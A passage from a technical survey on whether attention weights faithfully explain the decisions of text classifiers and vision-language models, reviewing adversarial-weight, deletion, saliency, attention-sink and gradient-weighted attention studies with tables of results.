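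A long text has too many possible sets of inputs to check them all, so the gradient order may not be the best one. This does not weaken the case against attention, since one smaller decisive set is enough to show that the attention order does not give the smallest. A more serious limitation is that the test counts only changes of decision, so an input that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 60% is treated as having no effect.

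The encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed much sooner in word-level models with a convolutional encoder, whose hidden vectors cover only a word and its near neighbours. Decisions changed sooner still in models without an encoder, where attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient, or better. The results of both papers thus point to the same cause, which is that the encoder mixes information from different words. Attention weights apply to hidden vectors, but a heatmap over words assumes that each vector still represents the word at its position.

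### Uniform weights, new seeds and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text and inserted them into a model whose other parts had been trained with different ones. This method does not show that any trained model would produce such weights by itself.

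Wiegreffe and Pinter restricted their tests to LSTMs on six of the binary classification datasets. They first trained versions of each model with all weights fixed at the same value. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds:

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
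| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made almost no difference on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excluded both datasets from their further tests.

But the baseline only identifies tasks that can be solved without attention, and a model trained on such a task can still use it. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their models with uniform weights from the start, so the other layers could adapt. Tutek and Šnajder substituted uniform weights in models that had already learned to use attention. For the same type of attention, this lowered F1 on 20 Newsgroups by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with uniform weights.

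In a second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies between runs by training eight models from different seeds and comparing their attention weights with those of the original model. The weights were stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for this group. Haab and colleagues later saw large differences between equally accurate runs on data in which the important items were known.

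To find out whether the weights contain useful information about words, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The network had to use the transferred weights in both training and testing. They also trained an adversary, a complete LSTM with attention that learns to imitate the original model's outputs while attending elsewhere. Its loss for each text is

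L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the change in the predicted probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attention weights of the adversary, a, and those of the original model, b. A larger λ increases the adversary's reward for attention weights that differ from the original model's. This method has to find one set of model parameters that works for all the texts, unlike the search by Jain and Wallace.

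The simple network's F1 scores depended on the source of its weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned, although the difference on SST was small. The LSTM's attention is therefore not arbitrary, since it tends to select words that are informative even out of context. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than uniform weights.

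On IMDB, however, the adversary itself classified about as well as the original model. With the setting used in the table, its F1 was 0.905, although its attention diverged from the original by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On Diabetes, a similar divergence lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. How much attention can change without lowering F1 therefore depends on the dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the adversary's attention is not an equally good alternative, because its weights perform poorly when another model uses them. The same result also supports Jain and Wallace's warning. The IMDB adversary classifies reviews accurately while attending to words that are of little use on their own, presumably because the LSTM has moved information from other words into their hidden vectors. Anyone who saw only its accuracy and heatmaps would be misled about which words mattered.

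Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. An adversary that copies the original model's outputs also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention. And a researcher who doesn't know which words are relevant cannot tell whether an adversary has found another sensible set of words or attends to irrelevant ones.

### Different weights, same output

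Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the reasoning behind the adversarial tests. They argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide one explanation of an output without it being the only one. A review might contain both "the acting is terrible" and "what a waste of time", with either phrase enough for a negative prediction. A heatmap that highlights the first phrase would not be false just because another could highlight the second. Jain and Wallace mention this possibility, but they would want the model to highlight all the plausible explanations.

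Alternative weights are also easy to find for purely mathematical reasons. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words. Because the weights must sum to one, they have 178 degrees of freedom, and keeping a single output fixed removes one more. A search that can choose new weights for each review therefore has 177 degrees of freedom for a review of average length.

Different weights can even produce exactly the same vector, so that nothing after the attention step could reveal which ones the model used. Suppose a text has three hidden vectors, and the third is the average of the first two:

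h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the model computes

0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 0.8h₃ = 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 0.4h₁ + 0.4h₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 it computes the same vector. One heatmap highlights almost only the third word, while the other leaves it blank. (A softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but it can come as close as necessary.)

Different attention weights can give the same weighted average even when no hidden vector is an exact average of others. If each vector contains d numbers, keeping the weighted average and the sum of the weights unchanged imposes d + 1 conditions. A text with more than d + 1 words therefore always has other weights that give the same average. Records in the Diabetes dataset have 1,858 words on average, far more than the few hundred numbers in a typical hidden vector of these models.

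Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, credit Brunner and colleagues (2020) with a theoretical treatment of this identifiability problem (whether a model's output determines its attention weights). Brunner and colleagues split attention weights into an effective part and a part that has no influence on the result. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the average unchanged, because h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is zero. Removing the component in that direction turns both sets of weights into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the strong contrast in each heatmap comes entirely from the part that has no influence.

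Each heatmap can still be an accurate record of the computation, even though different weights can produce the same output. A model with a weight of 0.8 on the third vector did take most of its average from that vector. But the heatmap is a bad guide to what would happen without it. Removing the vector and rescaling the other two weights to 0.5 each leaves the output unchanged.

A further reason why new weights may have little effect applies even when the average does change. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a linear final layer can score each hidden vector separately before averaging:

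W(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

If the vectors of a text have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the predicted probability stays between 0.87 and 0.89 whatever the attention weights are. Ordinary LSTMs come close to this. On AG News, a single hidden vector predicted the correct class with an average probability of 0.89, whichever word it belonged to. The LSTM had spread the evidence over the whole text, including words unrelated to the topic.

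### Keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests

None of the tests so far depends on whether the heatmaps look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement. A person can tell whether the highlighted words would be good reasons for a decision, but not whether the model used them. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the heatmap. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) follows this advice and tests faithfulness by deleting words and observing the effect on the model.

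An experiment in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) shows that plausibility and faithfulness do not always go together in practice. The researchers trained LSTMs to recognise how one party in a sentence feels about another, or whether it helps or harms the other. Annotators had marked the words that show this relation, called rationales. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", for example, "hurt" shows the relation between socialized medicine and Medicare. The researchers added a loss that rewards attention to the rationales.

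This attention supervision raised accuracy on both datasets. On GFBF, where the rationales are usually one or two words long, accuracy in distinguishing helpful from harmful relations rose from 80.4% to 88.7%. On MPQA, which has longer rationales, accuracy in classifying sentiment as positive, neutral or negative rose from 62.4% to 68.7%.

To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time to find the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, from highest attention weight to lowest, to find that word. They also added up the weight on the words ranked above it, which would be about 0.5 if attention were random.

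On GFBF, when the model was right, supervision reduced the number of words to check before reaching the decisive word from 8.5 to 2.0, and the attention weight on words ranked above it from 0.78 to 0.10. Without supervision, attention was worse than random, and in a typical case it fell on the target, such as "Medicare", instead of the word that expresses the relation.

On MPQA, the supervised attention looked better to people but was not faithful. Online workers compared heatmaps for sentences that both models had classified correctly. They preferred the supervised model's heatmap in 34.7% of comparisons and the unsupervised model's in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest. Finding the most influential word required checking 17 words in order of attention weight, and the words ranked above it held 0.69 of the weight, a larger share than with random attention.

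Masking single words may make the MPQA result look worse than it is. One rationale in MPQA is the phrase "has no greater desire than", and a model could rely on the phrase without depending heavily on any one word. Zhong and colleagues offer another reason, which is that long rationales include redundant words and so teach the model to attend to words it does not need.

In the MPQA result, the more accurate of the two models also had the more human-like attention, so comparing them would show the expected positive link between human-like attention and accuracy. But the most influential word was usually not among those with the largest attention weights, so the link is not evidence that the better model succeeded by relying on the highlighted words.

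### Making attention more faithful

If the trouble comes from encoders that mix words together, keeping each hidden vector closer to its own word should help. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways of doing this. The simplest to describe, called tying, adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between each hidden vector hₜ and the word's input vector eₜ:

L_tying = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives F1 with the model's own attention and the number of percentage points lost when the researchers shuffled the weights:

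| Dataset | F1, ordinary | Loss from shuffling | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the models much more dependent on their own weights. The evidence also became less spread out. On AG News, the average probability of the correct class, as predicted from a single hidden vector, fell from 0.89 to 0.62.

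Greater dependence on the weights satisfies Jain and Wallace's second condition, but it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A model could be sensitive to its attention weights even if the vectors that decide its output still contain information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder recommend that anyone who wants to read attention weights as explanations use methods such as tying, but they say these methods are not sufficient.

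Adding layers may make the problem worse. In a preliminary test on IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered an ordinary LSTM's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Each additional layer can spread more information between words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and changed the average instead. They gave each word in the vocabulary a score s that does not depend on context, so that the model computes Σᵢ αᵢsᵢhᵢ. They tested the method with five encoders, including BERT, a pretrained Transformer, and deleted words from the input until the decision changed. With additive attention, the type used in most of the 2019 experiments, the simplest version of the method gave these averages:

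| Words deleted in order of | Share deleted, ordinary model | Share deleted, with word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 44% | 39% |
| Gradient | 36% | 21% |
| Weight times gradient | 32% | 17% |

The method mainly improved the rankings that use the gradient. Deleting only the word with the largest attention weight changed 7.3% of decisions, down from 8.4%. The likely reason is that a word's influence now depends on αᵢ times sᵢ. The gradient with respect to αᵢ takes sᵢ into account, but a heatmap of the raw weights does not. The paper therefore does more to improve the explanations we can get from a model with attention than to make the attention map itself explanatory.

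Its results for ordinary models extend the earlier findings about encoders to a Transformer. When words were removed in order of attention weight, the decision changed after 41% were gone if the encoder processed each word separately, 56% with an LSTM and 59% with BERT. However, the BERT weights come from one attention layer placed on top of the model, not from the heads inside it.

### Saliency methods as an alternative

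Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned the purpose of such repairs, asking in their paper's title why anyone should use attention as explanation "when we have saliency methods". These methods estimate directly how much each input affects the output. Lopardo and colleagues agree, and support this position with a mathematical comparison.

They analysed a classifier with a single attention layer. With one head, its output is

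f = Σₜ αₜ (w · vₜ)

Here vₜ is the value vector of word t, and w is the weight vector of the final layer. The model classifies a text as positive if f is above zero. An attention map shows the attention weights but leaves out w · vₜ. Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.30 and a w · vₜ of 0, while another has an attention weight of 0.05 and a w · vₜ of −4. The first word is six times as bright in the heatmap but contributes nothing to f, while the second lowers f by 0.2.

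Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector:

∇f = αₜ Wᵥᵀw + (αₜ / √d) [w · (vₜ − Σₛ αₛvₛ)] Wₖᵀq

Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query, and d is the key length. The first term is the effect of changing what the word contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how attention is distributed. Both are proportional to αₜ, which is why gradients and attention correlate to some extent.

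If the attention weights are held fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments, only the first term remains. In this model Wᵥᵀw is the same for every word, so the length of the gradient ranks words exactly as attention does. Even perfect agreement between attention and this gradient measure would not show which words push the output up or down. Multiplying the gradient by the word's input vector solves this, because the first term then becomes αₜ(w · vₜ), the word's signed contribution.

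They also analysed LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For a long text in which no word occurs twice, the coefficient of word t is approximately

βₜ ≈ (3/2) [αₜ(w · vₜ) − α′ₜ(w · v′ₜ)]

The primed symbols belong to the placeholder at the same position. LIME therefore measures how much more the word contributes than the placeholder would. In the two-word example, if the placeholder contributes nothing, the coefficients are 0 and −0.3.

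These formulas hold for one layer without the additional non-linear steps of a full Transformer. To check a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers and six heads on IMDB. For one negative review, LIME's coefficients had a correlation of −0.42 with the average attention in the first layer, while their absolute values had a correlation of 0.67. In that review, attention roughly indicated how strongly words affected the prediction, but not whether they pushed it toward positive or negative. We can't tell from one review how general this is.

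Saliency methods also have problems. They can disagree widely about the same model. In deletion tests by Chrysostomou and Aletras, using BERT with additive attention on IMDB, changing the decision required deleting 23% of words when they were ranked by leaving out each word in turn, but 69% when they were ranked by the gradient times the input. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation between explanation methods and argue that agreement between them doesn't test their quality without a known right answer. That objection also applies to the correlations reported by Jain and Wallace. Methods that delete or replace words have a further problem, because they produce texts unlike those in the training data, and a model may behave unusually on such texts.

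*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats attention as a record of routing in a language model that was told not to use a particular word. Where the context most strongly favored the word, the share of attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The weights show where the model could take information from, but not what it did with that information. These figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads whose attention differs between failures and successes.

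### Disagreements about facts and about meaning

The two sides of the 2019 dispute agree on more of the evidence than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations, and their own adversarial experiments confirm that a trained model can attend to very different words and produce nearly the same outputs. The remaining disagreement was over questions of degree, such as how much attention can change before performance suffers. Experiments can answer that question for a particular model and dataset, and the answers for IMDB and Diabetes already differ.

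Whether an explanation has to be the only one depends on how one defines explanation. Jain and Wallace want to know which words are responsible for an output. By that standard, a second heatmap that fits the output equally well undermines the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite researchers who count any plausible account of a decision as an explanation, even an inaccurate one. Under that definition, alternative heatmaps don't undermine the first, and only studies with people can show whether an explanation is good. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that requiring a unique explanation makes sense for someone who wants to understand how the model as a whole connects inputs to outputs.

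Researchers also disagree about what attention weights should explain. Serrano and Smith ask about the inputs to the attention layer, while Jain and Wallace ask about the words of the text. If the encoder has mixed information from different words, a model can do well on the first question and badly on the second. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret predictions that stay the same when the weights are changed. Tutek and Šnajder count this against a model's interpretability because it leaves more competing explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter do not consider it a defect in itself if training is unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

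In the example with three hidden vectors, whether the weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 explain the output depends on the definition of explanation. They are a faithful account of how the model computed its average. They are a poor guide to which vector is necessary for the output, since removing the third changes nothing. The weights alone also can't show which word mattered, because the third vector may contain little except information from the other two words.

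## Whether attention explains the answers of multimodal models

A raw attention map from a large multimodal model is usually a poor guide to what an answer depends on. Tokens exchange information before the layer from which researchers take the map, and a few image tokens can receive most of the attention while contributing almost nothing to the answer. Maps that combine attention with gradients do better in most tests. A correlation between agreement and accuracy can help explain a model's success only if the attention is faithful.

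### Mixing across heads and layers

The text classifiers of the 2019 dispute had one attention layer on top of an encoder, and much of the mismatch arose because the encoder mixed words together. A VLM mixes information in every layer. Each head h adds a weighted sum to the vector xᵢ of token i:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ xⱼ Wʰ

Here αᵢⱼʰ is the head's attention weight from token i to token j, and the matrix Wʰ determines which part of xⱼ the head passes on. A network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

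By the middle layers, xⱼ also contains information from outside patch j. The image encoder has usually mixed information between patches already, and each layer of the language model adds more from earlier tokens. A large weight on the patch with a dog's ear may therefore retrieve information about the whole dog or the sofa next to it.

Information can also reach the answer indirectly. Suppose the question word "colour" attends to a car in one layer, and the answer token attends to the word "colour" in a later one. The answer then depends on the car, but a heatmap of the answer token's own attention to the image does not highlight the car.

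Averaging over heads hides how much each head matters. A head can attend sharply to an object while its matrix passes on almost no information about that object, and a few other heads may supply most of the information the model uses. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) offers evidence for such heads. In its illustrated examples, the average map of just 20 heads still concentrates on the object that the model has to locate. When the researchers masked those heads, attention to the object disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place.

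### Attention sinks

Some image tokens receive large attention weights whatever the question is. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, drew attention maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B and found the same irrelevant patches highlighted for "knife" and "cup". Most of these patches, called visual attention sinks, lie in the background. Their hidden vectors have extremely large values in the same few coordinates as the beginning-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models.

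Kang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these sink tokens by stopping the text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They also measured how much each image token adds to a text token, using the length of the vector αᵢⱼ xⱼ W, and found that sinks contributed much less than other image tokens. The attention weight αᵢⱼ multiplies the vector xⱼ W, so even a large weight adds little when that vector is very short.

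Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten VLMs on V\*, the benchmark about small objects. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the target's box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In the layer where sinks were strongest, they received 24% to 81% of the attention within the image in seven models and at most 12% in the other three. The language model seems to affect this share more than the image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24%, respectively.

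The sinks' keys point in almost the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks by moving the part of each key that lies along this direction to the median for the image. The attention mostly returned to the text sink, and the target's own attention did not increase. But the target often became the most-attended place in the image, because the sinks no longer outranked it. The table covers the seven models whose layers all attend to the whole input:

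| Model | Attention held by sinks | Strongest token on target, raw map | Strongest token on target, sinks removed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% | 41% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 59% | 59% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28% | 23% | 68% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% | 50% |

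In the four of these models with strong sinks, the edit changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

This is a serious problem for a study of agreement and accuracy. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between accuracy and how often the strongest token falls on the target is about −0.46 with the raw maps and 0.31 with the cleaned ones. Neither value is significant with so few models, but the sign of the correlation depends on tokens that hardly affect the answers.

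Removing every sink by default would also be a mistake. Most layers of Gemma-4 attend only to a window of nearby tokens, so the question tokens often cannot attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size. Removing them changed the model's output considerably, so Gemma-4 does use these strange-looking patches.

It is less clear whether moving attention from sinks to the rest of the image improves answers. In heads that already attended mainly to image content, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' weight to the other image tokens. Scores rose on all their benchmarks. The gain was six points for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMVP, a test of visual detail, but mostly less than one point for the newer Qwen2-VL-7B on general benchmarks. When they applied the change to all heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers.

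The method shares out the freed weight in proportion to the existing weights, so these gains do not show that better-placed attention helps. If two image tokens have weights of 0.10 and 0.05, they might rise to 0.30 and 0.15, so the head attends more to the image but still gives the first token twice the weight of the second. Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed attention onto the image, which raised attention to the target by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged.

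### Rollout and gradient-weighted attention

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to recover the indirect paths through other tokens. It averages each layer's weights over heads into a matrix A, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

Rollout = Ã_L Ã_{L−1} … Ã₁, where Ã_ℓ = ½ (A_ℓ + I)

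Suppose the word "colour" gives a weight of 0.8 to the car and 0.2 to itself in the first layer. In the second layer, the answer token gives 0.9 to "colour" and 0.1 to a tree. A heatmap from the second layer shows only the tree. In the rollout, the car has a value of 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 and the tree has 0.05, so the car is more than three times as bright as the tree.

Rollout treats the model as if it only averaged vectors. It ignores what the matrices Wʰ pass on and weights all heads equally. A sink therefore keeps its full weight even if it contributes very little, and rollout cannot show that an input counted against an answer.

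Gradient-weighted attention brings in the answer. Its simplest form multiplies each weight by the gradient of the answer's score y with respect to that weight:

eⱼ = αⱼ × ∂y/∂αⱼ

In the invented review with three sentences, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sentence scores are −1, 3 and 1, so the products are −0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The first sentence has the largest weight, but its negative product correctly marks it as evidence against the decision.

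A method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021 combines this idea with paths through several layers. It starts with the identity matrix as a relevance matrix R and updates it at each layer:

R ← R + Ā R, where Ā is the average over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry matrix multiplication. Setting negative products to zero leaves only connections that support the answer, so the final map again cannot show evidence against it. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026) adapts the approach to VLMs that generate text, using gradients from selected output tokens.

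Gradients should reduce the influence of sinks, since changing the weight on a nearly empty vector hardly affects the answer, but they do not remove it completely. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) examined cases where the brightest point of a map missed the queried object. With average attention, 90% to 100% of these misses landed on a sink, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 98% for the gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues. These percentages do not show how often each method misses.

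### Whether the weights get the sign right

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether the input that an explanation ranks highest really supports the model's answer. They removed that input, x\*, and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x\*)_ŷ

If the explanation gives x\* a positive weight, confidence should fall and ΔC should be positive. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has the wrong sign. If an explanation allows negative weights, a strongly negative weight should go with a rise in confidence.

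The table gives the researchers' results for VisualBERT and LXMERT, two Transformers that answer questions about images, averaged over three ways of removing inputs. The last column is the average loss of confidence after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of inputs.

| Explanation | Wrong sign | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 47% | 0.03 |
| Raw attention | 45% | 0.14 |
| Rollout | 43% | 0.07 |
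| Attention times gradient, last layer | 29% | 0.13 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 21% | 0.32 |

Raw attention was hardly better than random weights at picking an input that supports the answer. But removing the inputs with the most attention lowered the model's confidence several times as much as removing random ones, so the weights contain information about which inputs matter. Although rollout was designed for models with many layers, it identified influential inputs less well than raw attention did.

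In simpler models with one attention layer, raw attention had the wrong sign in 31% of cases, and attention times gradient did in 7%. When Liu and colleagues added layers to text classifiers, nearly all the methods got worse.

A defender of attention can rightly object that the formula never made a weight indicate a sign, but readers of a heatmap usually take a bright region as a reason for the answer. Liu and colleagues trace the failures to the missing sign, though their own breakdown suggests that this is only part of the problem. On a VQA dataset, raw attention was wrong in 40% of cases. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 27%, by only the gradient's size to 25%, and by both to 6%. The size probably helps by moving inputs with little effect, such as sinks, out of first place.

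The test has the same weakness for all the methods, since it considers only one input and counts a change in confidence of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5. If a model has several pieces of evidence for its answer, removing any one may cause only a tiny change whose sign means little.

### Changing the text under an X-ray

If a heatmap explains how a model relates an image to a sentence, it should change when the sentence changes. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GLoRIA, a model trained to match chest X-rays with sentences from radiology reports. For each word, GLoRIA computes attention over the regions of the X-ray. The researchers averaged these weights over the sentence and compared the result with boxes around the body parts the sentence refers to.

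The maps looked reasonable at first, with an AUROC of 0.69. The researchers then altered the sentences but kept the original boxes. For example, they changed "Small right pleural effusion is stable" to "Small left pleural effusion is stable", which should have moved attention to the other lung and reduced agreement with the original box. Agreement hardly changed, even for sentences about only one lung. Replacing the sentence with one from another patient's report also made almost no difference. Agreement fell clearly only when they replaced the boxes with random ones from other images.

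A radiologist also rated the maps from 1 to 5. The maps scored 3.1 for covering the relevant area, 1.8 for leaving out irrelevant areas and 1.7 for being intuitive.

The test shows that the map carries little information about the sentence, but it doesn't show whether the map is faithful. If GLoRIA's matching score also doesn't depend on the word "left", the map accurately reflects a model that hasn't learned to tell left from right. If the score changes with the word but the map doesn't, the map omits something that affects the output. Sikarwar and Kreiman's experiment with shuffled questions is closer to the second case, since accuracy fell while agreement hardly changed.

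Newer medical models have not solved the problem. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to heatmaps from medical VLMs:

- whether the map overlaps the marked finding more than it overlaps shifted or random boxes
- whether it matches outlines drawn by radiologists
- whether covering the highlighted patches changes the output, with one run of the model for each of 256 patches

Every VLM failed at least one of the three tests. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so the tests are probably not too strict for medical images.

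### Deleting what the map highlights

The largest effect of masking attended regions comes from a model that does part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a small module to Qwen3-VL-8B. The VLM writes a sub-question, the module attends to the image with that sub-question as a guide, and the resulting 32 vectors go back into the VLM's reasoning. The researchers then masked the regions to which the module attended most:

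| Masked regions | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| Random regions, equal number | 77.7% |
| Regions with the most attention | 36.5% |

An accuracy of 36.5% is about what guessing would achieve on V\*. The random control makes this stronger evidence than the masking test by Mann and colleagues, which had none.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the module's attention is faithful. Their result shows that the attended regions contain what the model needs. But V\* questions are about small objects, and covering the right object makes the question unanswerable for any model. A box that a person drew around the object would pass the same test, although it has no connection with the model's computation. On questions with one small piece of evidence, deletion therefore measures whether a map covers the evidence as much as whether the map is faithful.

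The attention also comes from the added module, not from the VLM's own heads. Training rewarded the module for matching a map from another vision-language model, which directly favored highlighting relevant objects. The result cannot be extended to Qwen3-VL's ordinary attention maps.

Those ordinary maps did badly in *AnswerMap* (2026), which builds a heatmap without using the model's internal states. The method cuts an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows the model one band at a time. For each band, it asks whether the queried thing is there and records the probability of "yes". The value of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

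Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

The first test asked the model to point at an object and checked whether the map was high at that point. The second covered the top 8 of 64 cells in grey and counted how many correct answers changed. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B on RefCOCOg, where the model had to point at described objects, and on two question-answering datasets:

| Map | AUROC at the model's own point | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
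|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

A combination of coarser grids, with three and five bands in each direction, raised AnswerMap's AUROC to 0.85.

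Deleting the most-attended cells did more damage than deleting random ones on TextVQA, where the answer is usually written somewhere in the image, but not on GQA. Gradient-weighted attention was much better on both datasets, in line with the results of Liu and colleagues.

*AnswerMap* attributes the poor result for attention to sinks. This is plausible for deletion, since a handful of sinks can occupy several of the eight deleted cells. It explains the AUROC of 0.38 less convincingly, since four sinks among several hundred tokens could lower that score by only 0.01 or 0.02. Many ordinary background cells must also have received more attention than the place where the model pointed. The result also depends on the model, as the best attention layer of Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.63.

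AnswerMap's own map does not record how the model answered either. It combines the answers to 16 new questions about strips of the image, and a strip that is enough to answer from may have played no part in the original answer. Such a map can pass a deletion test by marking where the evidence is, as a human-drawn box can.

The average results may also combine different kinds of cases. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues' 2026 paper *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input and that often no single attended region is necessary. This would be expected when an image contains the same information twice, such as a town's name on both a road sign and a shop window.

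### Shifting attention in language models

Researchers can change how much attention an input receives instead of deleting it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this in small text-only language models. They studied punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". Replacing these tokens could harm a model's predictions, and adding commas at clause boundaries could help, so the tokens matter in some models.

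If they matter because of the attention they receive, more attention should improve predictions. The researchers added a constant δ to the score of every function token before the softmax:

A′ = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + B), with B = δ for function tokens and 0 for others

Attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24% at the strongest setting, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models. Predictions showed signs of getting worse in the larger LLaMA model, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the contents of their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive mostly describes the model's behaviour rather than causing it.

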